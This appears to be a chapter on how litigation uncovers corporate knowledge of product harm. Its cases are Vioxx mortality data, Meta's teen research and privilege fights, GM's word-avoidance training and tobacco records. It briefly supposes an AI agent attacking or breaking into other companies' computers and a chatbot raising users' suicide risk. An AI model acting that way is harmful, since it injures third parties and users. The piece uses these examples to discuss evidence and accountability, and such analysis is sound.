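Which kind of evidence matters most depends on the question. For punitive damages, a message can matter more than a study. But messages are easy to misread. A Bayer official wrote of the company's cholesterol drug Baycol that Bayer would have to give the FDA bad news if it asked, but couldn't give what it didn't have. Plaintiffs presented this as evidence that Bayer was trying to obscure the drug's dangers, though it could also have been a clumsy statement of the obvious. The company's data were stronger evidence. According to *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (Kesselheim and Avorn, 2007),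 by 1999 Bayer had received reports suggesting that Baycol was ten times as likely as similar drugs to cause a dangerous breakdown of muscle, and it did not process all of them.

Testimony under oath carries a penalty for lying, and the other side can question the witness. Testimony can still be false, as when a General Motors engineer denied knowing of a change to the ignition switch that he had approved. Raw data are harder to dispute. Tesla's crash file settled what the car had detected on Card Sound Road, although the two sides still argued about what that meant.

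### What a verdict decides

The US drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because studies had linked it to heart attacks. Thousands of patients sued. Pringle's *Merck Vioxx Litigation Score Card*, by a critic of the company, counted five wins for plaintiffs and four for Merck by September 2006, although the juries were judging the same drug and much the same conduct.

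The juries disagreed partly because each had to decide what had caused one person's heart attack. In one trial, the defense blamed the plaintiff's age, family history, cholesterol and lack of exercise, according to LexisNexis' summary, *Grossberg v. Merck*. Merck won an earlier case, brought by Frederick Humeston, largely because a Harvard cardiologist doubted that Vioxx, rather than stress, had triggered his heart attack, according to Marcus's *The family business*. A judge later threw out that verdict, and in 2007 a second jury found for Humeston.

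The maker of a dangerous product can win in court because a plaintiff must usually show that the product was more likely than not the cause of the injury. Suppose 100 people in a large group would have had heart attacks anyway, and a drug raises the number to 150. The drug has caused 50 heart attacks, so each victim has only a one in three chance of being among those 50. On these figures alone, all 150 should lose. The figures alone would favor them only if the drug more than doubled the risk. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that raised the risk of suicide by half.

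Lawsuits can also drive a safe product off the market. Kesselheim and Avorn give the example of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Its maker withdrew it after lawsuits based on flawed science blamed it for birth defects. Even after a verdict or settlement determines who pays, scientists still have to work out whether the product causes the harm.

### How researchers used the Vioxx records

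In April 2008 the medical journal JAMA published two studies based on documents from the Vioxx lawsuits. One of them, *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008), examined trials in which Merck had tested whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. For two of the trials, it compared what Merck had published about deaths with what the company had told the FDA and what its own statisticians had calculated.

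In April 2001 a Merck statistician counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to a placebo. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was about three times as high (95 percent confidence interval, 1.55 to 5.77). That July, Merck reported to the FDA 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

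The two sets of figures differ mainly in which deaths Merck counted. The statistician had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. For the FDA, Merck apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient had stopped treatment. Psaty and Kronmal acknowledge that such a count can be more sensitive if a drug does harm only while people take it. But that count misses people who become ill from a drug, stop taking it and die more than 14 days later.

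Kronmal also reanalyzed Merck's raw data through the end of both trials. He counted 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on the placebo, about twice the death rate, and found that much of the difference came from heart disease. In their 2004 and 2005 articles, Merck's researchers listed deaths but included no statistical tests and called the drug generally well tolerated.

Merck called the JAMA articles false, misleading or lacking context. It said that consultants hired by trial lawyers had done the analyses, that the journal had given it no chance to respond before publication, and that it had given the FDA complete mortality data. Its representatives said the company later sent the agency revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

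Merck's defense is partly right, because by December 2001 the FDA had enough information to ask whether the people overseeing the remaining trial knew that more patients were dying on Vioxx. Merck replied that the differences were small and probably due to chance. But Psaty and Kronmal mainly objected to the timing. Merck had the intention-to-treat result in April 2001 but did not submit that analysis to the FDA until 2003, and then without detailed comment. The trial continued for about two more years with no independent board monitoring its safety, and in that time another 20 patients died in the Vioxx group and another 12 in the placebo group.

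In the other JAMA study, Joseph Ross and three colleagues concluded that Merck's employees or hired writers often drafted articles about Vioxx and then recruited academics to appear as authors. Of 24 articles on clinical trials, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only half of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or payments to the author. Merck said the outside authors of its trial reports had been closely involved in the research.

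One member of Ross's team had read all the documents, and the others had checked a selection. A writer for the magazine The Rheumatologist searched the same public database. He confirmed examples of ghostwriting, but also found a doctor whose review article was on the team's list even though the only document naming that doctor was an unrelated grant request to another company, made about ten years earlier. Anyone can make such a check when the documents are public, but outside engineers still can't check the full analysis of Toyota's throttle software. Researchers can now do the same kind of work on opioid makers, because a public archive held more than 3 million documents from the opioid lawsuits by April 2023, according to *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*.

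Reanalysis like Kronmal's is rare. Wieland and colleagues found that only 20 percent of the studies they reviewed used quantitative data from a company's own research. Most relied on memos, letters and similar records, which are better evidence of a company's plans than of a product's effects.

### What drug lawsuits revealed

Kesselheim and Avorn, two Harvard physicians, reviewed eight drugs and concluded that litigation had brought out new data on the side effects of each. Eli Lilly, for example, agreed in 2005 to pay $690 million to settle more than 8,000 suits over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic linked to weight gain and diabetes. The settlement kept the discovery documents secret, but documents from other Zyprexa suits later showed that Lilly had told its sales staff, "Don't introduce the issue!!!"

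Not all of the disclosures came from lawsuits by injured patients. Public Citizen sued the FDA to get safety data on the painkiller Bextra. New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for withholding trials that suggested a higher suicide risk among adolescents taking the antidepressant Paxil, and the company released the data.

Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already been in court, so their review is better evidence of what lawsuits can do than of how often they do it. They acknowledge that new trials and clinical experience also contributed to the changes they describe. Their account of Paxil gets the order of events partly wrong. They write that an FDA warning followed the government's lawsuit and investigations, but the warning they cite dates from March 2004, and the attorney general did not sue until June.

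They also say that the public learned through a subpoena, five years late, that a published Vioxx trial had left out some heart attacks. The subpoena did make people pay attention, but the FDA had already posted the three missing cases on its website in February 2001, as the drug researcher James Wright pointed out in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal.

### Who was paying the experts

Many of the researchers who study these documents have worked for plaintiffs. Kronmal had been a paid expert against Merck, though Psaty had not taken part in the lawsuits. All four people who wrote the ghostwriting study had been paid consultants for plaintiffs, and five law firms had retained Wright. McHenry discloses in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article about ghostwriting, that he had consulted for a law firm since 2003.

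Four months before the review appeared, Avorn testified for a man suing Merck, according to *Merck didn't reveal Vioxx risks, professor says* (Finch, 2006). The review's disclosure line reads "None reported". If Avorn took no fee, he may have had nothing financial to declare, but readers should have been told that he had taken a side in one of the disputes he was reviewing.

Policy & Medicine's *Letters to the Editor* (2010) recounts that Laurence Hirsch, a former Merck spokesman, made this complaint about medical journals and plaintiffs' experts in general in 2009. He had an interest too. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, since the people who know a case's documents best are usually those whom one side paid to read them. Psaty and Kronmal handled the problem well by disclosing Kronmal's work, using only public documents and posting them online, so that Merck or anyone else could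 look for mistakes.

### Questions to ask of an unsealed AI document

Readers can put these questions to the Tumbler Ridge chat logs and to any internal records that follow.

- Is it complete? A reply, an attachment or a blacked-out paragraph may change the meaning. The Tumbler Ridge logs will lack the conversations about weapons.
- What was the writer's job? A red-teamer whose report is full of dangerous answers may simply have done the job well.
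- Which version of the model does it describe, and with which safeguards? Results from an early version may not apply to the one the public used.
- How often did the problem occur? An agent that attacks another computer in three runs out of ten is far more worrying than one that does so in three out of 100,000.
- Who picked this document, and from how many? If nobody drew a random sample, it can't show what was typical.
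- What did the company do next? It may have fixed the fault within a week, or released the model anyway.
- Was the information already public? Complaints against OpenAI have repeated facts that the company or the press had published months earlier.
- Who is explaining the document, and who paid them? It is worth opening the exhibit itself before relying on a lawyer's description of it.

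## What do the cases against Meta show about studying harm while being sued?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years employed social scientists to study how its products affect people. Families, school districts and states have brought thousands of claims accusing it of harming teenagers, and their lawyers have used discovery to obtain the scientists' studies and messages between employees. In some of the messages, researchers describe company lawyers trying to change or stop a study because of the litigation.

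### What the studies found

In November 2025, six school districts quoted much of the research in a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The table lists the main studies.

| Year | Design | Result the districts quote |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Survey of 20,000 US Facebook users, matched with a month of their activity | 3.1 percent had severe problems with their use, 55 percent mild ones |
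| 2019 | Survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions | 12.5 percent had "problematic use" |
| 2019 | Survey of 30,000 Instagram users in May, repeated in October | Teenagers had significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas |
| 2019 | Survey of 2,503 people aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2022 | Survey and interviews of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85 percent of those in the US thought social media could be addictive |
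| 2023 | Study following 4,000 US teenagers through a school year | Early results: 37 percent often used Instagram without much attention, and 28 percent had trouble controlling their use |
| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40 percent of teenagers reported low attention to their Instagram use, and 20 percent little control over it |

Meta's researchers generally avoided the word "addiction". They defined problematic use as feeling guilty or out of control about Facebook and also having problems with sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, both "very often" or "all the time".

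These figures are easy to misread. In the 2019 survey, 6 percent of teenagers who had wanted to kill themselves said the feeling started on Instagram. Those teenagers are a small share of all teenagers, and people can be wrong about where a feeling began. The jump from 3.1 to 12.5 percent doesn't show that the problem grew, because the researchers had changed the questions and added other countries. Clinicians mostly see people who are already struggling.

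The districts have a stronger point about what Meta told the public. The company published an estimate that at most 3.1 percent of US Facebook users had problematic use, and it left out the 55 percent with mild problems. Mark Zuckerberg had received both figures, and he agreed in his deposition that 3 percent of billions of people is "a lot of people". Meta could answer that mild problems don't meet its definition, but its researchers' next survey cast doubt on 3.1 percent as an upper limit.

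### The experiment Meta stopped

A survey can't easily show whether Instagram makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on Instagram. In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment that could. With the research company Nielsen, they planned to ask some people, chosen at random, to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using them as usual. Because the groups were chosen at random, any later difference between them would probably come from stopping.

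In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, saying that bad press about the company had influenced the participants' answers. The worry was reasonable, because people who know they have given up Facebook may report what they expect to feel. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, doubted that bad press could explain the whole effect. Another employee asked whether Meta would "look like tobacco companies" if it kept bad results quiet and they leaked. A larger, better-designed study could have tested Meta's explanation, but the districts say Meta never ran one.

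In December 2020, US senators asked Meta whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was associated with more signs of depression or anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions. The districts call this a lie. The answer may have been literally true, since the pilot, as the districts describe it, did not single out teenage girls. But it gave senators no hint that Meta had run an experiment on Facebook and depression a few months earlier.

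### Meta's answer

Meta has a good example of the selective quotation it complains about. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for the states said that one in five teenagers in an internal survey felt worse after using Meta's apps. Meta's lawyers pointed to the 41 percent in the same document who felt positive, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, said in his opening statement that there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that the research shows no clear link between teenagers' use and lower well-being.

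Both numbers are accurate, but they are relevant to different questions. The 41 percent would matter most if Meta had to show that Instagram is good for the typical teenager. But the states accused Meta of hiding a danger, and a company can owe a warning to one customer in five even if twice as many are happy. The average also obscures serious incidents. In a 2021 internal survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 13 percent said they had received unwanted sexual advances in a single week on the platform, and 8.4 percent had seen content about self-harm.

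### Two verdicts and a settlement

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of breaking state consumer protection law by presenting its products as safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise. In March 2026, jurors watched a deposition in which lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about the company's research on young users' bad experiences and its response, as Lee (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The case ended in $942 million in damages, according to The Next Web. Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a separate trial over social media addiction.

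The Oakland trial opened on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first for a coalition of 29 states. Their first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and consultant on safety for young users. He testified about an email he had sent Meta's chief product officer. In it, he wrote about the gap between the rate of harm Meta reported and the much higher rate that young people described in his research.

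Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will pay $12 billion, and up to $17.1 billion in total if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions for teenagers and comparable payments. Meta (2026) promptly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to limit teenagers' access at night, hide "like" counts from them by default, and check users' ages more reliably. The claims of families and school districts continue.

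The settlement ended the presentation of evidence in open court. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had been due to testify. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was going to decide the case herself, with the jury only advising her, but she will now make no findings on whether Meta hid its research from the public.

In exchange, the states got an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, raw data, internal documents and messages, and can report problems directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, though it can reject the auditor's particular recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies, by contrast, opened the companies' files to the public.

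### Zuckerberg's email

On September 14, 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's researchers had found that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The newspaper got the research from Frances Haugen, an employee who had copied internal documents. The next day, Zuckerberg told his top executives in an email that the events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

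Torrez obtained the email in discovery, and it became public early in 2026. The fullest account is a report by The Verge, also published by Digitpatrox as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring its problems. Meta, by contrast, reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies and drew more criticism for it. He felt that Meta deserved praise for its research, but that journalists would use any study to argue that the company was not doing enough.

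In the passages of the email that The Verge quoted, Zuckerberg raised a question and complained at length, but did not order anyone to stop the research. Some coverage made the email sound more decisive. Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, described it as asking whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treated it as an argument for cutting back, and objected that Apple, unlike Meta, does not run a social network.

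Two executives argued for continuing. Javier Olivan, who then ran Meta's central product teams, called trying to understand these problems "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting the work to harms with some clear correlation to the use of Meta's products. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed. A few days later Guy Rosen, who led work on harmful content, set out a range of options. The mildest was to bring together the teams that studied highly sensitive subjects, so that Meta could better control who saw their work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and pay outsiders for any studies Meta needed.

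The executives chose to centralize. Mosseri was about to testify to Congress and warned that announcing the change afterward would "make it look like I was hiding something", so Meta announced it before his testimony. The company says it still studies sensitive subjects such as teenagers' well-being, and the clinician survey and the large studies of 2023 came later.

A leak, rather than a lawsuit, prompted this discussion. Zuckerberg complained about journalists and about documents getting out, and the federal court did not begin coordinating the social media suits until October 2022. Protecting companies from liability would therefore have done little to ease the worry he described. He did have the law in mind to some degree, because he put "privileged and confidential" in the email's subject line, but New Mexico obtained the email anyway.

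The researchers had their own reasons for caution. After the leak, Meta published annotated versions of their presentations that played down the findings, and one author complained that the company was "throwing us under the bus". In 2023 another employee objected to calling the study of 4,000 teenagers MYST, short for Meta & Youth Social Emotional Trends, because a catchy name would sound more interesting if the study leaked.

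### The lawyers and the teenage study

Four documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, after the coordinated suits had begun, are better evidence of the effect of litigation. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia, which had sued it separately, and then demanded them back, saying that they contained privileged legal advice. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they were not protected.

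Williams read the four documents in private and described them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion*, dated October 23, 2025. In the first two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove the parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because it posed a risk in lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" their research, among other things.

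Williams rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost the privilege through its inadequate list of the withheld documents and through its executives' public statements about how it handled research. But she agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied. Under District of Columbia law, the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and the party invoking it has to show only probable cause. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability. She added in a footnote that the question of whether Meta had actually acted on the advice was not before her.

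Meta asked her to reconsider. She refused in January 2026, accusing the company of "sleight of hand" in its new description of the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

### Why other judges disagreed

A week after that refusal, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled discovery in the federal cases, reached the opposite result on the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Kang agreed that the privilege should not protect a lawyer who tells a client to destroy evidence, and then asked whether Meta had lost any evidence.

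Meta told him it had not. It had kept versions of the MYST documents and the slides from both before and after the lawyers' advice, and employees swore that they had not destroyed anything. On the first two documents, Kang found that staff had discussed changing the study proposal but had left the disputed language alone. They had edited the slides, but the originals survived. He ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. The messages about the lawyers' advice stayed privileged. Kang left the plaintiffs free to try again, and warned that his ruling would lose its basis if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

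State attorneys general tried again, but Kang refused them on May 18 and ordered Meta to produce the original version of the slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different law. Kang had to follow the Ninth Circuit, which in civil cases requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies, while Williams applied the lower standard of probable cause. Kang also considered the employees' sworn statements, which Williams declined to do. But the main difference was what each judge counted as misconduct. Williams found it enough that the advice would make Meta's liability harder to establish, while Kang looked for destroyed or irreversibly altered evidence and found none.

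A Los Angeles judge who considered the documents on January 15 went further in Meta's favor. The judge held that a lawyer's advice about what a company should research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in the litigation. Plaintiffs may tell a jury that Meta changed a study or kept it private, but they may not see the legal advice that led to the decision.

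The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, and NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, supported Meta in the District's appeals court. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they argued that Williams's reasoning could strip protection from almost any advice on reducing legal risk, since all such advice may make a company harder to sue. They gave the example of a lawyer who tells employees not to write "this is negligence" in their notes, because the phrase may record one person's loose opinion rather than what the company knows. They also warned that companies would stop asking for advice if they couldn't predict whether it would stay private.

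The Chamber's objection works well against a broad reading of Williams's order, but its examples mostly concern wording. They do little to justify a lawyer blocking a study, because that prevents the finding from being made, while correcting a careless phrase in a report leaves the finding in place.

On July 16, 2026, the appeals court denied Meta's request for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a trial judge before the case is over, which courts reserve for extreme errors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the court held that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error. This does not mean the court agreed with her, so the scope of the exception in the District remains uncertain.

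Kang's solution requires an earlier version to compare against. Suppose a lawyer for the heater company had told the engineer to take the word "scorch" out of her memo. If the company had kept her first draft, the burned man's lawyers could have compared it with the final memo. If the lawyer had instead told her to cancel the endurance tests, there would be no earlier version, and the advice would stay secret under the Los Angeles ruling.

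### What the researchers asked

Meta's privilege claims began to weaken in the federal case during the summer. On August 21 Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the company use privilege broadly to stop a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), though she questioned whether that work was relevant. She raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege again when she approved the settlement. In September a federal judge ordered the company to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

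More documents became public in late October, this time without the earlier redactions. In one, a researcher wrote that "Legal is trying to block or redesign" a study of young people that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. The wording closely matches Williams's description of the third document. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the questions that followed. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only social support and positive outcomes, and whether the lawyers would let them follow teenagers over time if the study did not concern Facebook or Instagram specifically. One wrote, "Our understanding of feedback is that legal will not approve a longitudinal study".

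O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how companies influence science, sees this as an attempt to design a study that could not find harm. A survey that asks only about benefits will find only benefits, and a short study is likely to miss slow changes. This reading is plausible, but the quoted messages are from researchers trying to work out what the lawyers would accept. They don't include the lawyers' answers, and the lawyers may have had objections that the researchers didn't mention.

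The lawyers' objections delayed or changed the research but did not stop it. Meta launched MYST in 2023, after senior leaders had resolved a dispute with the legal department. The study followed teenagers over a school year and asked about their control over their Instagram use. Its early results were unflattering, and the districts say Meta never published them. Nobody outside the company yet knows which questions the researchers dropped, but the earlier drafts that Kang ordered Meta to produce might show this.

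Most headlines about the same release focused on notes of a meeting about turning academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the rise in teenagers' mental illness. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, cautions against assuming that the plan worked. Andrew Gelman, a statistician whom an executive apparently hoped to recruit, says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and critic of Haidt, says Meta never approached her to shape her public views. Researchers who doubt Haidt's conclusions because of the evidence now have to answer the suspicion that Meta prompted their criticism.

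### Did silence protect Meta's rivals?

Zuckerberg thought that companies that studied less had an easier time. The lawsuits partly support this. In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' lawyers took 12 pages to set out what Meta knew about harm to its users, compared with seven for TikTok, six for Snap and three for YouTube. Meta's research gave them more to quote, although Meta also runs two of the largest platforms and a whistleblower had already leaked some of its documents.

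Companies with less research than Meta were sued too. The districts accused Snap of both knowledge and "willful blindness", and used its lack of research against it. The Los Angeles jury found YouTube liable alongside Meta, even though Zuckerberg had named YouTube as a company that avoided attention by choosing not to look for harm.

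## Do lawsuits lead companies to test less and write less down?

Long before social media, lawyers had a theory that could explain Zuckerberg's complaint. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that US courts reward chemical companies for not testing what they sell. Wagner later argued that lawsuits can uncover what regulators miss. The two arguments are compatible because discovery can reveal only what a company has found out.

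### Wagner's argument

A person who blames a chemical for her cancer must offer research showing that it can cause that kind of cancer, then show that it probably caused hers. If nobody has done the research, she usually loses before trial. She can't afford to do it herself, and the government tests few chemicals. By 1987 it had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated. The manufacturer could do the research, but if it found a danger, it would be supplying the evidence its victims lacked. Wagner called these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

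Some states protect a company that kept up with the best science of its day, but Wagner thought this protection too unreliable to encourage testing. Plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and if a jury decides that the company's testing fell slightly short, the company loses its protection and its own bad results can be used against it. Research during a lawsuit is riskier still. In a later essay, Wagner quotes Joseph Sanders, who studied the suits over the nausea drug Bendectin and called such research a "lose-lose proposition". A study that found harm would help the plaintiffs, and their experts would attack any small flaw in a study that found none.

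Wagner's main evidence was that more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research. She also cited a 1984 National Research Council review. The law requires companies to test drugs and pesticides, and the review found enough data for at least a partial health assessment of 92 percent of drugs and 94 percent of pesticides. The figure for largely unregulated chemicals was only about 10 percent.

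These figures are good evidence that companies test when the law requires it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of lawsuits. A company with no fear of being sued would still save money by skipping tests that its customers can't check, and Wagner blamed markets and regulators as well as courts. She also wrote that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect testing for harms that develop slowly. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability would lead companies to learn the right amount about their risks. Wagner replied that he had assumed victims could prove their cases without the companies' research.

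She limited her argument to harms that are slow and hard to trace. Ignorance protects a company much less if the injury is immediate, or if the illness is so rare that it points to a single substance. The invented heater company would gain little by not testing its switch, because a fire investigator can find a stuck switch in the ashes. The same distinction applies to AI. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim can often trace the attack. Harm from a chatbot that slightly raises its users' risk of suicide is harder to trace, because suicide has many causes and the chatbot's maker holds most of the data that could separate them.

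### Four ways to avoid a record

Record avoidance takes four forms, and each leaves an injured person with something different to work with.

| Form | At the heater company | What the burned man could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Nobody runs the endurance tests | An expert's opinion that a careful manufacturer would have run them |
| Not writing | The engineer warns her manager in the corridor | Both people's testimony under oath |
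| Routing through lawyers | The company's lawyers commission the tests | The underlying facts, which privilege does not cover |
| Early deletion | The company erases all email after 30 days | Surviving copies, and sanctions if the company already had a duty to keep the email |

Not testing does the most harm to safety, because then even the company doesn't know about the switch. In the other three cases, somebody there knows and could still fix it, although that becomes less likely as people leave and forget.

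### A model of the decision to test

Suppose a company has sold a product for some years, and there is a 10% chance that it contains a hazard. A test would reveal the hazard, and fixing it would cost $60 million. If the hazard exists and nobody tests for it, the company expects to pay $100 million in future claims, all of which the fix would prevent. But people who are already injured could use the test record, adding $50 million to what the company pays them.

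If the hazard exists, the company therefore pays $110 million with a test (the fix plus the extra claims) and $100 million without one. It is better off not testing, even if the test is free. But the test would benefit society as a whole, because the $60 million fix prevents about $100 million of harm, if the claims roughly match the injuries. The extra $50 million only moves money from the company to people it has already hurt.

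Now suppose that courts treat failure to test as a fault in itself, raising the untested company's expected cost to $150 million. Testing then saves the company $40 million if the hazard exists. The probability of that is 0.1, so testing saves the company money on average if it costs less than $4 million (0.1 × $40 million).

In general, the company tests if

cost of test < *p* × (*U* − *F* − *R*)

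where *p* is the probability of the hazard, *U* is what an untested company would pay, *F* is the cost of the fix and *R* is the extra cost of having the record. If the part in brackets is negative, a stronger suspicion makes testing less attractive. At a probability of 0.5, a free test would cost the company $5 million on average, compared with $1 million at 0.1. Only when the probability passes 0.6 would the company fix the product, and it would do so without testing first, because $60 million is then less than the claims it expects.

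Before a product goes on sale, it hasn't hurt anyone, so *R* is zero, and in this example the company would pay up to $4 million for a test. The model therefore predicts that fear of lawsuits will discourage research on products already in use more than it discourages testing before launch.

The model leaves out several things that could affect the decision to test. The test finds nothing nine times in ten, and a clean result can reassure customers and help defend the company in court. A test can also give a wrong result and lead to a needless fix. Plaintiffs may never find the record, which makes *R* smaller. A regulator may require the test, or require the company to report what it finds. The model also treats the company as one person, but the manager who decides may expect to leave before anyone sues. Wagner quotes two other scholars: "evidence disappears, or the managers do". Nobody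 knows realistic values for *R*, so the model can show that a company might have a reason not to test, but not how often companies act on that reason.

### General Motors' words to avoid

On January 31, 2008, General Motors (GM) held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. The slides became public in 2014 as an attachment to GM's *Consent Order* (2014) with NHTSA, the car safety regulator, which settled the agency's case over GM's delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. Much of the session was a candid review of recent recalls and their causes. The trainers blamed one recall partly on a group that had had four managers in four years and had not trained its staff properly.

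The trainers then told engineers to ask how they would react if a major newspaper reported what they had written, and showed them a list of several dozen terms to avoid. The list included lurid terms such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "widow-maker", but also words engineers need in their work, including "defect", "failure", "dangerous" and "safety". Engineers were to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and to write that something defective "does not perform to design".

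Part of this was good advice. "Broke & separated 10mm", one of the suggested replacements for "failed", is more informative. The trainers also compared comments from employees who drove company cars. A report that the wipers repeatedly ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes is more useful to an engineer than "Scary for the customer". But the trainers also listed "This is a safety and security issue" as an unhelpful comment, along with one about a fault that had almost caused an accident. Someone sorting through hundreds of reports needs to know which drivers thought they were in danger.

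One slide in GM's training used a memo from another carmaker to warn engineers to state only facts. In the memo, written in 1999, a DaimlerChrysler manager listed the pros and cons of a survey that NHTSA wanted on why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse. He wrote that a "significant risk" of the survey was that it could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". A plaintiff's lawyers later showed the memo at a trial. The manager was doing the calculation in the model, with the survey as the test. The slide did not cover whether the survey was worth doing.

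It is hard to tell whether the training contributed to the ignition switch disaster. Lawyers whom GM hired to investigate, led by Anton Valukas, found that some employees took no notes in important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers preferred it that way, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The investigators found no order against taking notes, according to Boosting Learning (2014), a blog that summarized the report. Employees who have watched colleagues answer for old emails can decide on their own not to take notes, even if the company never forbids it.

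The regulator's acting head, David Friedman, criticized GM in NHTSA (2014) for discouraging words that engineers need. GM agreed to disavow such statements in its training, and that promise outlasts the rest of the three-year agreement. Fox Business' *GM to engineers* quotes a spokesman as saying "Today's GM encourages employees to discuss safety issues". In a law journal article on the case, Jennings (2016) still listed "Don't Take Notes" among the habits that GM needed to change.

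A company can use lawyers to investigate an accident and still publish what they find. Lawyers conducted the Valukas investigation, interviewing 230 witnesses in 70 days and telling them that the conversations were confidential. When injured drivers asked for the interview notes, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that GM could keep them private, according to Courthouse News. But GM had already handed over the 325-page report and the documents it cited.

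### Tobacco research and the lawyers

The tobacco companies studied nicotine and smoke for decades, but their lawyers worked to control the results. In 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, recorded that he had advised a research manager to remove certain biological studies from the files and box them up. The company would then consider shipping them to its British parent. Wells advised the manager to tell his staff that they were clearing out "deadwood", and said that nobody should make notes or lists of what they removed. Lawyers also chose some of the outside research that the industry funded, to produce experts for trials.

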